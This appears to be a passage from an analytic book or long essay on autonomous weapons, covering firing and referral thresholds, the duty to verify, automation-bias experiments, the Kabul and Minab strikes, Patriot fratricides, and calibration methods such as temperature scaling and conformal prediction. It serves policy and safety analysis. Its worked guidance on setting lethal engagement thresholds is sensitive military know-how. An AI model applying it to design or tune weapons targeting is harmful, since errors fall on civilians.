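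The risk of delay depends mostly on whether the vehicle might attack first. If that is the only risk and the vehicle is 80 per cent likely to be hostile, the weapon should wait unless a hostile vehicle has more than an 89 per cent chance of striking before the second reading arrives. If the vehicle is 95 per cent likely to be hostile, the case for waiting is much weaker, and the weapon should stop waiting once that chance exceeds about 10 per cent.

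These figures apply only if the two sensors make independent mistakes. But a tractor towing a long pipe might fool both a camera and a radar. If the second sensor wrongly indicates a threat for 60 per cent of the harmless vehicles that fooled the first, the value of waiting drops from 3.2 to 1.2. A second camera running the same recognition software as the first may add even less.

The Pentagon has begun to count delay as a risk when it approves equipment. A memo on counter-drone systems, signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2026, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also says that lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.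 It does not change the rules for using the systems in operations. Counting delay is sensible, since a base without counter-drone defences is exposed while it waits for them. But safety tests provide information, and officials who have to justify only refusals will probably stop some tests too early.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are not civilians or civilian objects. Many governments interpret "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. A second look is plainly feasible if it would take ten seconds and endanger nobody, but not if it would let a missile reach a ship.

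The legal duty to check and the value of information usually favour the same choice, but they can differ when a commander cares little about civilians. Suppose the commander counts a false engagement as a loss of only 1 and a missed threat as 5. The firing threshold is then 17 per cent. A harmless reading from the second sensor would still leave the vehicle 31 per cent likely to be hostile, so the commander would fire anyway and the check would have no value. Article 57 still requires the attacker to make the check if it is feasible, whatever value he puts on the people in the vehicle.

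A weapon's design also affects what will later be feasible. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could have verified anything once it was close. If "feasible" covered only what a weapon can do after launch, armies could shrink their duty to verify by buying weapons with fewer sensors and no radio. It makes more sense to apply the duty to the choice of weapon too. An attacker who sends a drone without a working link when one with a link is available has passed up a feasible check.

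### If a robot can wait, does it need to kill?

Arkin's case for robots relied on their ability to wait, since they have no life to protect. The philosopher Nathan Wood accepts this in *The Problem with Killer Robots*. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that robots can process information faster than soldiers, aim better, and move closer when they are unsure. He argues that a robot with all these abilities would rarely need to kill anyone, a conclusion Arkin did not draw.

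Wood's argument relies on the principle of necessity, which forbids harm that is not needed for a military purpose. An army defeats its opponent by causing casualties, and a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, whether dead, wounded or captured. If a robot can put a soldier out of action by shooting him in the leg, killing him does more harm for no extra military advantage. Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned certain exploding bullets because they made death inevitable when disabling a soldier was enough. Wood thinks the same principle could apply to a weapon programmed to aim for the head or chest.

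He reaches a similar conclusion about insurgents through a different argument. Governments often call insurgents criminals, and police are expected to arrest criminals if they can. A government that instead wants to treat insurgents as ordinary enemy soldiers has to grant them the same protection from unnecessary suffering. Robots should be especially reluctant to kill in such wars because some of the people they shoot will turn out to be civilians.

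Wood accepts that killing is sometimes unavoidable, but he wants the robot to get a human overseer's permission before using force that it predicts will kill. It can act autonomously when it predicts that it will only wound. If nobody answers its request, it can still use force that it predicts will not be lethal. Wood admits that some civilians and friendly troops could die as a result, but he expects fewer deaths overall.

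"Shoot to wound" has no meaning for the many autonomous weapons that attack missiles, drones and vehicles. For armed drones, Wood answers that someone could approve the use of a Hellfire missile, or that an army could replace such drones with small ones carrying light arms. He notes that a Hellfire costs about $117,000 and a rifle round cents. But a rifle can't stop a tank, a wounded man may still press a detonator, and leg wounds can kill, particularly where no surgeon is near. Wood concedes that necessity alone would not rule out lethal robots if they proved militarily superior, but he insists that a government must establish that superiority in a legal review before it uses them.

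His proposal could also lead a weapon to shoot more innocent people. Suppose one person in five would die from a shot aimed to wound, and the designers count only deaths. The loss from a false engagement then falls from 20 to 4, and the firing threshold falls from 80 to 44 per cent. If 100 contacts were each 60 per cent likely to be hostile, a weapon that shoots to kill would hold fire every time. A weapon that shoots to wound would fire at all of them, hitting 40 innocent people and killing about eight of those. Its total loss would be lower because it would stop the 60 real attackers, but the 40 innocent people might reasonably object that the gentler weapon had made them less safe. An army that adopted Wood's idea should therefore keep the stricter threshold and treat the reduced harm as an extra benefit.

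Requiring permission protects people only if someone considers the particular case. To save time in air combat, Wood allows the overseer to give "blanket permissions" for whatever force the robot classifies as appropriate. An overseer who does this at the start of a battle has not judged any individual target. Blanket permission makes sense against incoming missiles, but it would remove most of the safeguard if the robot were fighting in a village.

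### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

People with hours to look can still misidentify a target. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Corolla. A strike team saw Ahmadi's car at a building it associated with the Islamic State group, and followed it for about eight hours as he drove around the city, picked up colleagues and loaded containers of water.

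Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, presented the findings of his official review that November. He called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the mistake to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with breakdowns in communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team was looking for a bomber in a white Corolla, and it read an ordinary working day as preparation for an attack.

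A calculation with invented numbers suggests how weak the evidence was. White Corollas are very common in Kabul. If the city had 5,000 and one carried a bomb, each would have had a one-in-5,000 chance of being the right car, based on the description alone. For the team to be 80 per cent sure, everything else it saw would have had to be about 20,000 times as likely from a bomber as from an innocent driver. Visiting a suspicious building is some evidence, but giving people lifts and carrying heavy containers are hardly any.

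The scale of the feared attack made the team's estimate even more important. Suppose the team thought that a bomb would kill 50 people and a mistaken strike would kill ten. If only lives count, firing is justified when the probability that the car carries a bomb is above about 17 per cent. A team that was 80 per cent sure of a bomb would have fired even after a 90 per cent reliable check found the car harmless. The check would have had to be more than 95 per cent reliable to change the decision. Once the team had settled on a high probability, watching for eight hours was worth little, because nothing it was likely to see would have changed its mind. It needed someone to ask how it had arrived at that probability.

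In line with this diagnosis, Said mainly recommended a "red team" (a separate group to challenge the strike team's assumptions), better sharing of information, and another look for civilians just before a strike. The video showed a child at the compound about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought the child was easy to miss if one wasn't looking. Seeing the child could have changed the judgement about civilian harm, or at least led the team to wait until the child had left, though it wouldn't have established who Ahmadi was.

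Waiting was also risky. The airport was close and crowded, and the team chose to strike in the courtyard partly because it expected fewer bystanders there than on the road. If the car had carried a bomb, letting it drive off could have led to far more than ten deaths. Said's finding that the team broke no law is therefore defensible. But it also means that a team can follow the current rules, watch for eight hours and still kill ten civilians, so a system that refers doubtful targets to a person needs more than that person's presence to prevent such mistakes.

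### When to refer a contact to a person

Statisticians call a program that can decline to decide a classifier with a *reject option*. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The program should decline whenever the expected loss from its best guess is greater than the loss from declining. For a weapon, this rule replaces the single firing threshold with two cut-offs. The weapon holds fire below the lower cut-off, fires above the upper one, and refers contacts between them to a person.

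The cut-offs depend on how much the person can add. The next table is based on the same losses of 20 and 5, a loss of 0.5 for the delay, and the assumption that the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's.

| How often the person is right | Value of asking at 80%, before the cost of delay | Probabilities at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 | 38% to 95% |
| 75% | 2.0 | 63% to 89% |
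| 60% | 0.8 | 77% to 82% |
| Approves whatever the machine recommends | 0 | None |

A person can help even if they are less accurate than the machine. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time still halves the expected loss at 80 per cent, provided that they make different mistakes from the machine. That usually requires different evidence, such as a report from a unit that can see the road or knowledge that a funeral is taking place nearby. An officer who sees only the machine's image with a red box around the target will often repeat its error.

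The officer also needs enough time. If each check takes a minute, one officer can assess ten contacts in ten minutes. If a raid produces 40 doubtful contacts in that time, 30 will go unchecked unless the officer rushes, which would make the checks less accurate. The range for referral should therefore narrow during a raid so that the officer sees the contacts for which a second opinion matters most. The army could also assign more officers, which is probably better when it can foresee the raid.

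Designers have to decide what happens if the officer is distracted or overloaded and does not respond. Both approval and veto systems put a person in front of the screen, but a weapon that needs approval will hold fire without a response, while one that the officer can only veto will attack. For targets that might be people, the law's default in cases of doubt favours requiring approval, but when a missile is a few seconds from a ship, a veto may be the only form of supervision that still lets the crew survive.

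Ukraine's new interceptor drones need a person to order every engagement, but not to fly them. In June 2026 the country's defence ministry said that an operator selects an incoming attack drone and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself, according to Outlook India. This works well for a slow drone that radar detects several minutes before it arrives, but much less well for faster threats.

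### How people respond to a machine's advice

All of this assumes that the person will disagree with the machine when the evidence warrants it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments with more than 500 participants in total, they simulated a drone operator's task. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures in which a symbol marked each target as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the targets again without the symbol and had to say which it was. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

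The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants still reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their initial answers had been right about 70 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to about 50 per cent after the robot's advice, no better than chance. When the robot agreed, they became more confident. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after drone strikes, and had urged them to treat the task as if it were real. It made little difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and a more human-looking robot had only a slightly stronger effect.

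Most participants were students or members of the public. They knew the task was a game, and a trained officer might be harder to sway. The pictures also passed so quickly that people had good reason to doubt their memory, and listening to an adviser may have been sensible. But the robot had done nothing to earn their trust, and they had formed an opinion before hearing from it. Asking officers to record their own judgement first, which is often proposed as a safeguard, evidently isn't enough.

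We can add this result to the referral calculation. The opinion of the person who is right 75 per cent of the time was worth 2.0 at 80 per cent, but it is worth only 0.67 if this person gives in to the machine in two out of three disagreements. If the delay subtracts 0.5 from that value, asking is barely worthwhile, and if it subtracts 1, the weapon would do better not to ask. An army that measures only how well its officers recognise targets would miss most of this problem, because it also needs to know how often they keep to their own judgement when they are right.

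In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore lead officers to trust AI too much if it teaches them only a little about it.

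In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgement. Making an independent judgement first can therefore help, though it did not protect Holbrook's participants. In the broadest comparison, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with software did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the software, and to do worse than the software alone when the software was better. Few of these experiments concerned weapons, but they give reason to doubt that adding a person always makes a system safer.

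Armies could insert test cases with known answers, including some in which the machine's recommendation is wrong, and measure how often officers catch the errors. Airport security services do something similar with images of fake weapons in luggage. During live operations, a fake contact could distract an officer from a real one, but armies could run the tests in exercises and use the results to set the two cut-offs.

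### Heller's argument about human judgement

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives the battlefield accurately, reasons well, feels no destructive emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Psychologists have documented for decades that real people fall far short of this standard, and combat makes them worse. Exhaustion, fear, anger and loyalty to the group affect whom soldiers see as a threat. If the law tolerates such soldiers, Heller argues, critics cannot reject a machine simply because it lacks human understanding or compassion.

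The 2006 US Army survey that Arkin used supports him. Wood reports that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines in Iraq agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and that 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Those with high anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. The Kabul strike also supports Heller, though less dramatically, because the people who misjudged Ahmadi's car were far from any fighting.

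Critics reply that Heller's comparison is fair only if he is as sceptical of machines as he is of soldiers, and does not compare real soldiers, with all their failings, to software that works as its manufacturer promises. Critics also point out that people collect the training data, label the examples and choose the threshold, so their biases can end up in the software, as Wood notes in a footnote, and then in every copy of the weapon.

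Armies can also correct for human weaknesses once they know about them. They can rotate tired crews, separate the officer who approves a strike from the one who proposed it, and set up Said's red team. Heller could answer that engineers correct software too, usually with more lasting effect, since every copy can be updated overnight. But engineers can only correct the flaws they have found. When circumstances change in a way nobody foresaw, a person is more likely than software to notice that something is wrong, for instance that the supposed soldiers are carrying a coffin.

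Heller is right that we can't infer that a decision was good from the fact that a person made it. Whether a machine would decide better is a separate question, and the answer is probably different for shooting at rockets than for searching a street. Researchers could test this by giving the same recorded contacts to trained officers, to the software, and to the two working together, then counting the false engagements and missed threats in each case. Until someone has done this for a particular weapon in realistic conditions, neither side should claim to have settled the question.

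### Whether any accuracy would be enough

Some critics would still object even if the machine won every such test. Simpson and Müller rejected Robert Sparrow's argument about responsibility, but he makes a different argument in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even enemies in war have to treat each other as persons. A soldier can do this while shooting at someone, if he recognises that the person's life matters and has a reason for the attack that he could give to that person. Sparrow concludes that because a machine can't recognise anyone in this way, sending machines to choose which people to kill expresses profound disrespect for those people, even if the machines choose accurately.

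In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), the ICRC argued that how people are killed matters as well as whether they are killed, and that this includes the process by which someone reached the decision. It now wants a treaty that bans weapons that are designed to target people or whose behaviour is too unpredictable, and restricts the rest. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 2026), a post on its law and policy blog, renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

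The most common reply is that older weapons are no more respectful. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates never sees its victims, and neither does an officer who orders a cruise missile strike. Sparrow can answer that someone chose those targets, whereas nobody chose the particular people an autonomous weapon attacks. That difference is real, but it is small if the officer knew no more about the people at the coordinates than a commander knows about the people an autonomous weapon will find. Sparrow also accepts that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Conventions change, and a society that had lived with accurate autonomous weapons for 30 years might no longer find them insulting.

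A harder question is how many deaths the objection can justify. Suppose that requiring an officer's approval for each attack leads to ten mistaken deaths a year, and letting the weapon decide alone leads to six. Someone who insists on approval accepts four more deaths a year so that a person makes every decision. Those four people would presumably prefer to live, and it is difficult to see how respect for them could require their deaths. On the other hand, people accept that a court should not let an algorithm convict defendants just because the algorithm would make slightly fewer mistakes, and many would feel the same about executions.

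If respect requires someone to consider the target as a person, referring the decision to an officer will often not provide it. An officer who approves a strike after looking at a box on a screen for ten seconds has met a formal requirement but has hardly recognised the target's humanity. Sparrow's argument therefore supports either slow, attentive human decisions or not using these weapons at all, and gives little support to quick approval. It does not apply to weapons that shoot down uncrewed drones and missiles, and is most persuasive where the ICRC applies it, to weapons that target people.

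### The rules on human control at the end of 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes it. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some supervised systems that defend bases and ships do not need this approval. The "appropriate" level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, so a commander who chooses only the area and the hours of operation might satisfy the rule in one case and break it in another.

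In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Department on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Department met the deadline or whether the directive will keep the phrase about human judgement. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Department about the revision and asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

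*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of the military's targeting doctrine that commanders approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a person initiates each action, and foresees a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That change would replace the approval step in the referral rule with a veto. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and it warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. These passages appear in a chapter on the future and do not authorise any weapon.

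A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This seems to conflict with the use of automatic guns to defend American ships, unless the official meant to exclude older systems that do not use AI. AP reports that Anthropic wanted a contract guaranteeing that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons, but Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Neither the directive nor any treaty bans such weapons as a class, so Hegseth's terms would rule out fewer uses than Anthropic wanted.

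Other governments also promise human control without defining it in much detail. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that relevant weapons must remain under human control. According to Outlook India, Israel says analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. The reported speed of approvals with Lavender, the Israeli database described earlier, raised doubts about how much those officers could check. Such statements set no minimum time or amount of evidence for an approval.

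International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, its group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, including the basics of a definition. The group left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. Drafts from the previous year called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

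The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states had proposed negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 countries supported such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the plan.

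The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 states had supported at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention so that no single government could veto it, but the countries that build most of these weapons might not join. Until the experts report in 2028, each government decides for itself, within the existing law of war, when a weapon has to wait and whom it has to ask.

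## Whether the system's probabilities can be trusted

The rules for firing, holding fire and asking an officer all depend on the probability that the contact is hostile. The worked examples took that number as given, but a real weapon gets it from software, which may be wrong in ways that nobody notices until the weapon has fired many times.

### Calibration and accuracy

*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities a system assigns match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a calibrated system assigns an 80 per cent chance of hostility to each of 100 contacts, about 80 of them are hostile. *Accuracy* is the share of contacts that the system labels correctly, and a system can have either without the other.

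On a night when an air-defence system detects 20 attack drones and 80 harmless contacts, software that gives every contact a 20 per cent probability of being an attack drone is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because it doesn't distinguish the attack drones from the other contacts. Software that gives every attack drone 60 per cent and everything else 40 per cent separates the two groups perfectly, but its probabilities are far off, and a system with a firing threshold of 95 per cent would never fire.

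Engineers check calibration with a *reliability diagram*. They group test contacts by the probability of being hostile that the system assigned them, work out what share of each group was really hostile, and plot that share against the assigned probability. A calibrated system produces a diagonal line, while an overconfident system's line falls below the diagonal at high probabilities. The *expected calibration error* summarizes the diagram as one number, the average gap between the assigned probabilities and the observed shares, weighted by the number of contacts in each group. The next table uses invented results for 1,000 contacts.

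| Stated probability of hostility | Contacts | Actually hostile | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 (10%) | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | 90 (45%) | 5 |
| 80% | 100 | 70 (70%) | 10 |
| 97% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 17 |

A weapon with a threshold of 95.2 per cent fires only at the contacts in the last row, where the gap is 17 points. The expected calibration error across all the contacts is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 17, or 3.7 points, which a buyer might think quite good. The 600 contacts in the first row, which the weapon would never attack, keep this average low. A buyer should ask for the gap above the firing threshold and the number of contacts used to calculate it, because with only 100 contacts in the last row, the true share could plausibly be from about 71 to 87 per cent.

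### What overconfidence does to the decision

If a false engagement is 20 times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 95.2 per cent. The table compares what the system's designers expect from 100 contacts in the last row with what happens.

| | If 97% are hostile | If 80% are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **False engagements if the system fires** | 3 | 20 |
| **Loss from firing** | 60 | 400 |
| **Loss from holding fire** | 97 | 80 |
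| **Better choice** | Fire | Hold fire |

The system fires because its estimate of 97 per cent is above the 95.2 per cent threshold, but the expected loss is five times what it would have been if the system had held fire. At the correct probability of 80 per cent, firing would make sense only if a false engagement were at most four times as bad as a miss.

Overconfidence also keeps doubtful cases from human review. In the earlier referral example, an officer's opinion was most valuable when a contact's probability was 80 per cent, and above 95 per cent the weapon fired without referral. If the software reports 97 per cent for a contact whose true probability is 80 per cent, the weapon fires without the officer reviewing the case.

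A system can also do harm by understating the probability that contacts are hostile. If it reports 90 per cent when 98 per cent are hostile, it will hold fire. The loss per hundred contacts will then be 98, whereas firing would have reduced it to 40. On a warship under missile attack, understating the probability could be more dangerous than overstating it.

### Overconfident networks and unfamiliar conditions

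Most recognition software is a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. Training rewards the network for giving the correct label a higher probability, even after it labels every training image correctly. Its confidence therefore moves towards 100 per cent on those images, and it reports similar confidence on new images, which it gets right less often. Guo and colleagues measured the effect in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). On a standard collection of small photographs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) was about 17 percentage points for a network with 110 layers and about 5 for an older network with five layers. Some later designs are much better calibrated, so a buyer has to measure the calibration of the particular model.

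Many networks must give probabilities that add up to 100 per cent across the labels they were trained on. A network trained only on tanks, lorries and buses has no label for a combine harvester, and may give "tank" a probability of 97 per cent because a harvester looks even less like a lorry or a bus.

The harvester is a small case of *distribution shift*, in which a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained and tested in. The best-known military figures are for Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing imagery and planning strikes. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Later versions of Maven may do better.

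The Maven figures measure accuracy, not calibration. If the software's stated probability also fell to 30 per cent in bad weather, a weapon using it would hold fire, and the only harm would be missed targets. The danger is software that is right 30 per cent of the time but still reports the same probability as in sunshine. An older experiment suggests that this is common. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues distorted test images by increasing amounts and found that both accuracy and calibration got worse.

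Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls such systems brittle. They may do better than people under normal conditions but fail badly outside them, because they cannot set their instructions aside and use common sense. Trumbull, writing for the Lieber Institute, adds that this problem can also arise when engineers train a weapon on artificial images that differ from a real battlefield, or when a weapon that keeps learning after launch changes its behaviour without anyone's input. An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. One Ukrainian developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged.

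### Changed base rates and the Patriot shootdowns

Even a score that is well calibrated on one mix of contacts is wrong on another. Suppose engineers test a weapon on equal numbers of targets and harmless objects, and 97 per cent of the contacts it scores at 97 per cent are targets, which is odds of about 32 to 1. Where harmless contacts outnumber targets by eight to one, Bayes' rule gives a contact with the same score an 80 per cent chance of being a target. Where they outnumber targets by 100 to one, the chance is 24 per cent. A commander who knew the new mix could easily correct the score, but most commanders would have to guess the mix.

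In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 friendly flights and mistakenly shot down two aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the radars of the about 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone. Two shootdowns in two million observations would be an error rate of one in a million.

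The Board also found that the equipment meant to prevent such mistakes performed very poorly. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio challenge. A missile never answers, but neither does an aircraft whose transponder has failed, so a silent contact isn't necessarily likely to be a missile. If transponders had failed on one flight in 100 (an invented rate), about 410 friendly flights would have been silent, compared with nine missiles. A silent contact would then have had only about a 2 per cent chance of being a missile.

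A British inquiry found a related fault in the rule that labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, to fit the known threat from Iraq.

### Outcomes that nobody checks

Armies could discover all these faults by comparing the stated probabilities with what the contacts turned out to be, but they can seldom do this when the system held fire. A vehicle the system doesn't fire on drives away, and nobody learns whether it was a troop carrier or a bus unless it later attacks someone. Most of the reliability diagram therefore stays blank, including the part just below the firing threshold, which designers need to judge whether the threshold is too high.

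The record of shots can also mislead. Suppose a system reports 97 per cent confidence in its targets and fires 100 times, hitting 80 real targets and 20 harmless objects. Investigators reach only some of the sites and discover five of the mistakes. If the army counts every other shot as correct, its records show a success rate of 95 per cent, and the system looks well calibrated because nobody found the other 15 mistakes. Engineers who then retrain the software on these records will train it to treat those 15 objects as targets.

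Sometimes the record doesn't even show whether software contributed to a strike. After reported AI-enabled strikes killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Hehir campaigns for binding rules on such weapons, but supporters of military AI face the same practical problem, because they cannot show a system is reliable without knowing which strikes it contributed to.

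A partial remedy is to record the probability the system gave for every contact and have a surveillance drone follow a random sample of those the weapon did not fire on. Following 50 out of 900 would give only a rough estimate, but the army has no evidence about these contacts yet.

### The Minab school

Testing recognition software cannot reveal that a database entry has gone out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, the Californian television station KEYT reports.

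The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. Targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the officials' images were older than reported or less detailed.

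The military was using Palantir's Maven system to plan strikes. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven too much and expected it to notice old or contradictory intelligence. But Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* makes clear there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes AI as one part of a process in which people kept the final decision. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

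Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Reviewers who saw only the old images would have had little reason to doubt the target. NDTV's headline, which puts AI "behind" the strike, goes further than the evidence. The firmest finding was also the earliest. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation held the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The Pentagon had not published its full report by mid-October 2026, so most other claims depend on anonymous officials.

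Staff who relied on Maven to flag outdated records seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that a record had been checked. If the software didn't compare old records with new images, the absence of a warning was equally likely whether the building was a barracks or a school, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate of which it was.

A record's age alone can lower the probability that it is correct. Suppose that 1 per cent of listed sites change their use each year (an invented rate). After seven years about 7 per cent have changed, so an entry that was certain when written now supports a probability of only 93 per cent. That is below the 95.2 per cent threshold for a loss ratio of 20, and few people would put the ratio for a school that low. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If all the entries had been seven years old, about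 68 would have been wrong at the assumed rate.

Checking a recent photograph would have taken little effort, but officials said that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finish the target list. After the attack, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence and flag anything that should disqualify a target, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The same article reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The mission's report is not legally binding.

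### Recalibration and conformal prediction

When the software ranks contacts well and only its probabilities are wrong, engineers can correct them afterwards. The simplest method is *temperature scaling*. Engineers take the logarithm of the odds for each contact, divide it by a fixed number called the temperature, and convert the result back into a probability. They choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples kept out of training. For the system that is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 97 per cent, a temperature of about 2.5 lowers the 97 to 80. A contact originally scored at 99.9 per cent then drops to 94 per cent, which is below the firing threshold of 95.2 per cent. Only contacts originally scored above about 99.95 per cent still pass.

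In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the large network's calibration error from about 17 percentage points to about 1. But the correction depends on the examples used to choose the scaling temperature. A value chosen using summer examples may be wrong in snow, and scaling does not correct for a database entry that is seven years old.

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of labels that will contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent. It works like this:

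1. Engineers run the software on, say, 999 labelled contacts that it has not seen before.
2. For each contact they note the probability that the software gave to the true label, and subtract it from one. A large result means that the software was badly surprised.
3. They sort the results from smallest to largest and take the 950th. Suppose it is 0.985.
4. For each new contact, the set then includes every label to which the software gives at least 1 − 0.985, or 1.5 per cent.

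If the software reports 97 per cent for "tank", 2 per cent for "school bus" and 1 per cent for "lorry", the set contains both the tank and the bus. The weapon should then hold fire or refer the contact to a person. The method catches the overconfidence even if nobody understands its cause. It assumes only that the new contact comes from the same source as the 999 examples, and needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

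The 95 per cent guarantee holds only on average over all contacts. If nine out of ten contacts are tanks and the rest are school buses, the sets of possible labels can include the true label for 99 per cent of the tanks, leave out "school bus" for 41 per cent of the buses, and still reach 95 per cent overall. Calibrating separately on buses solves that problem, provided that the engineers have enough pictures of buses.

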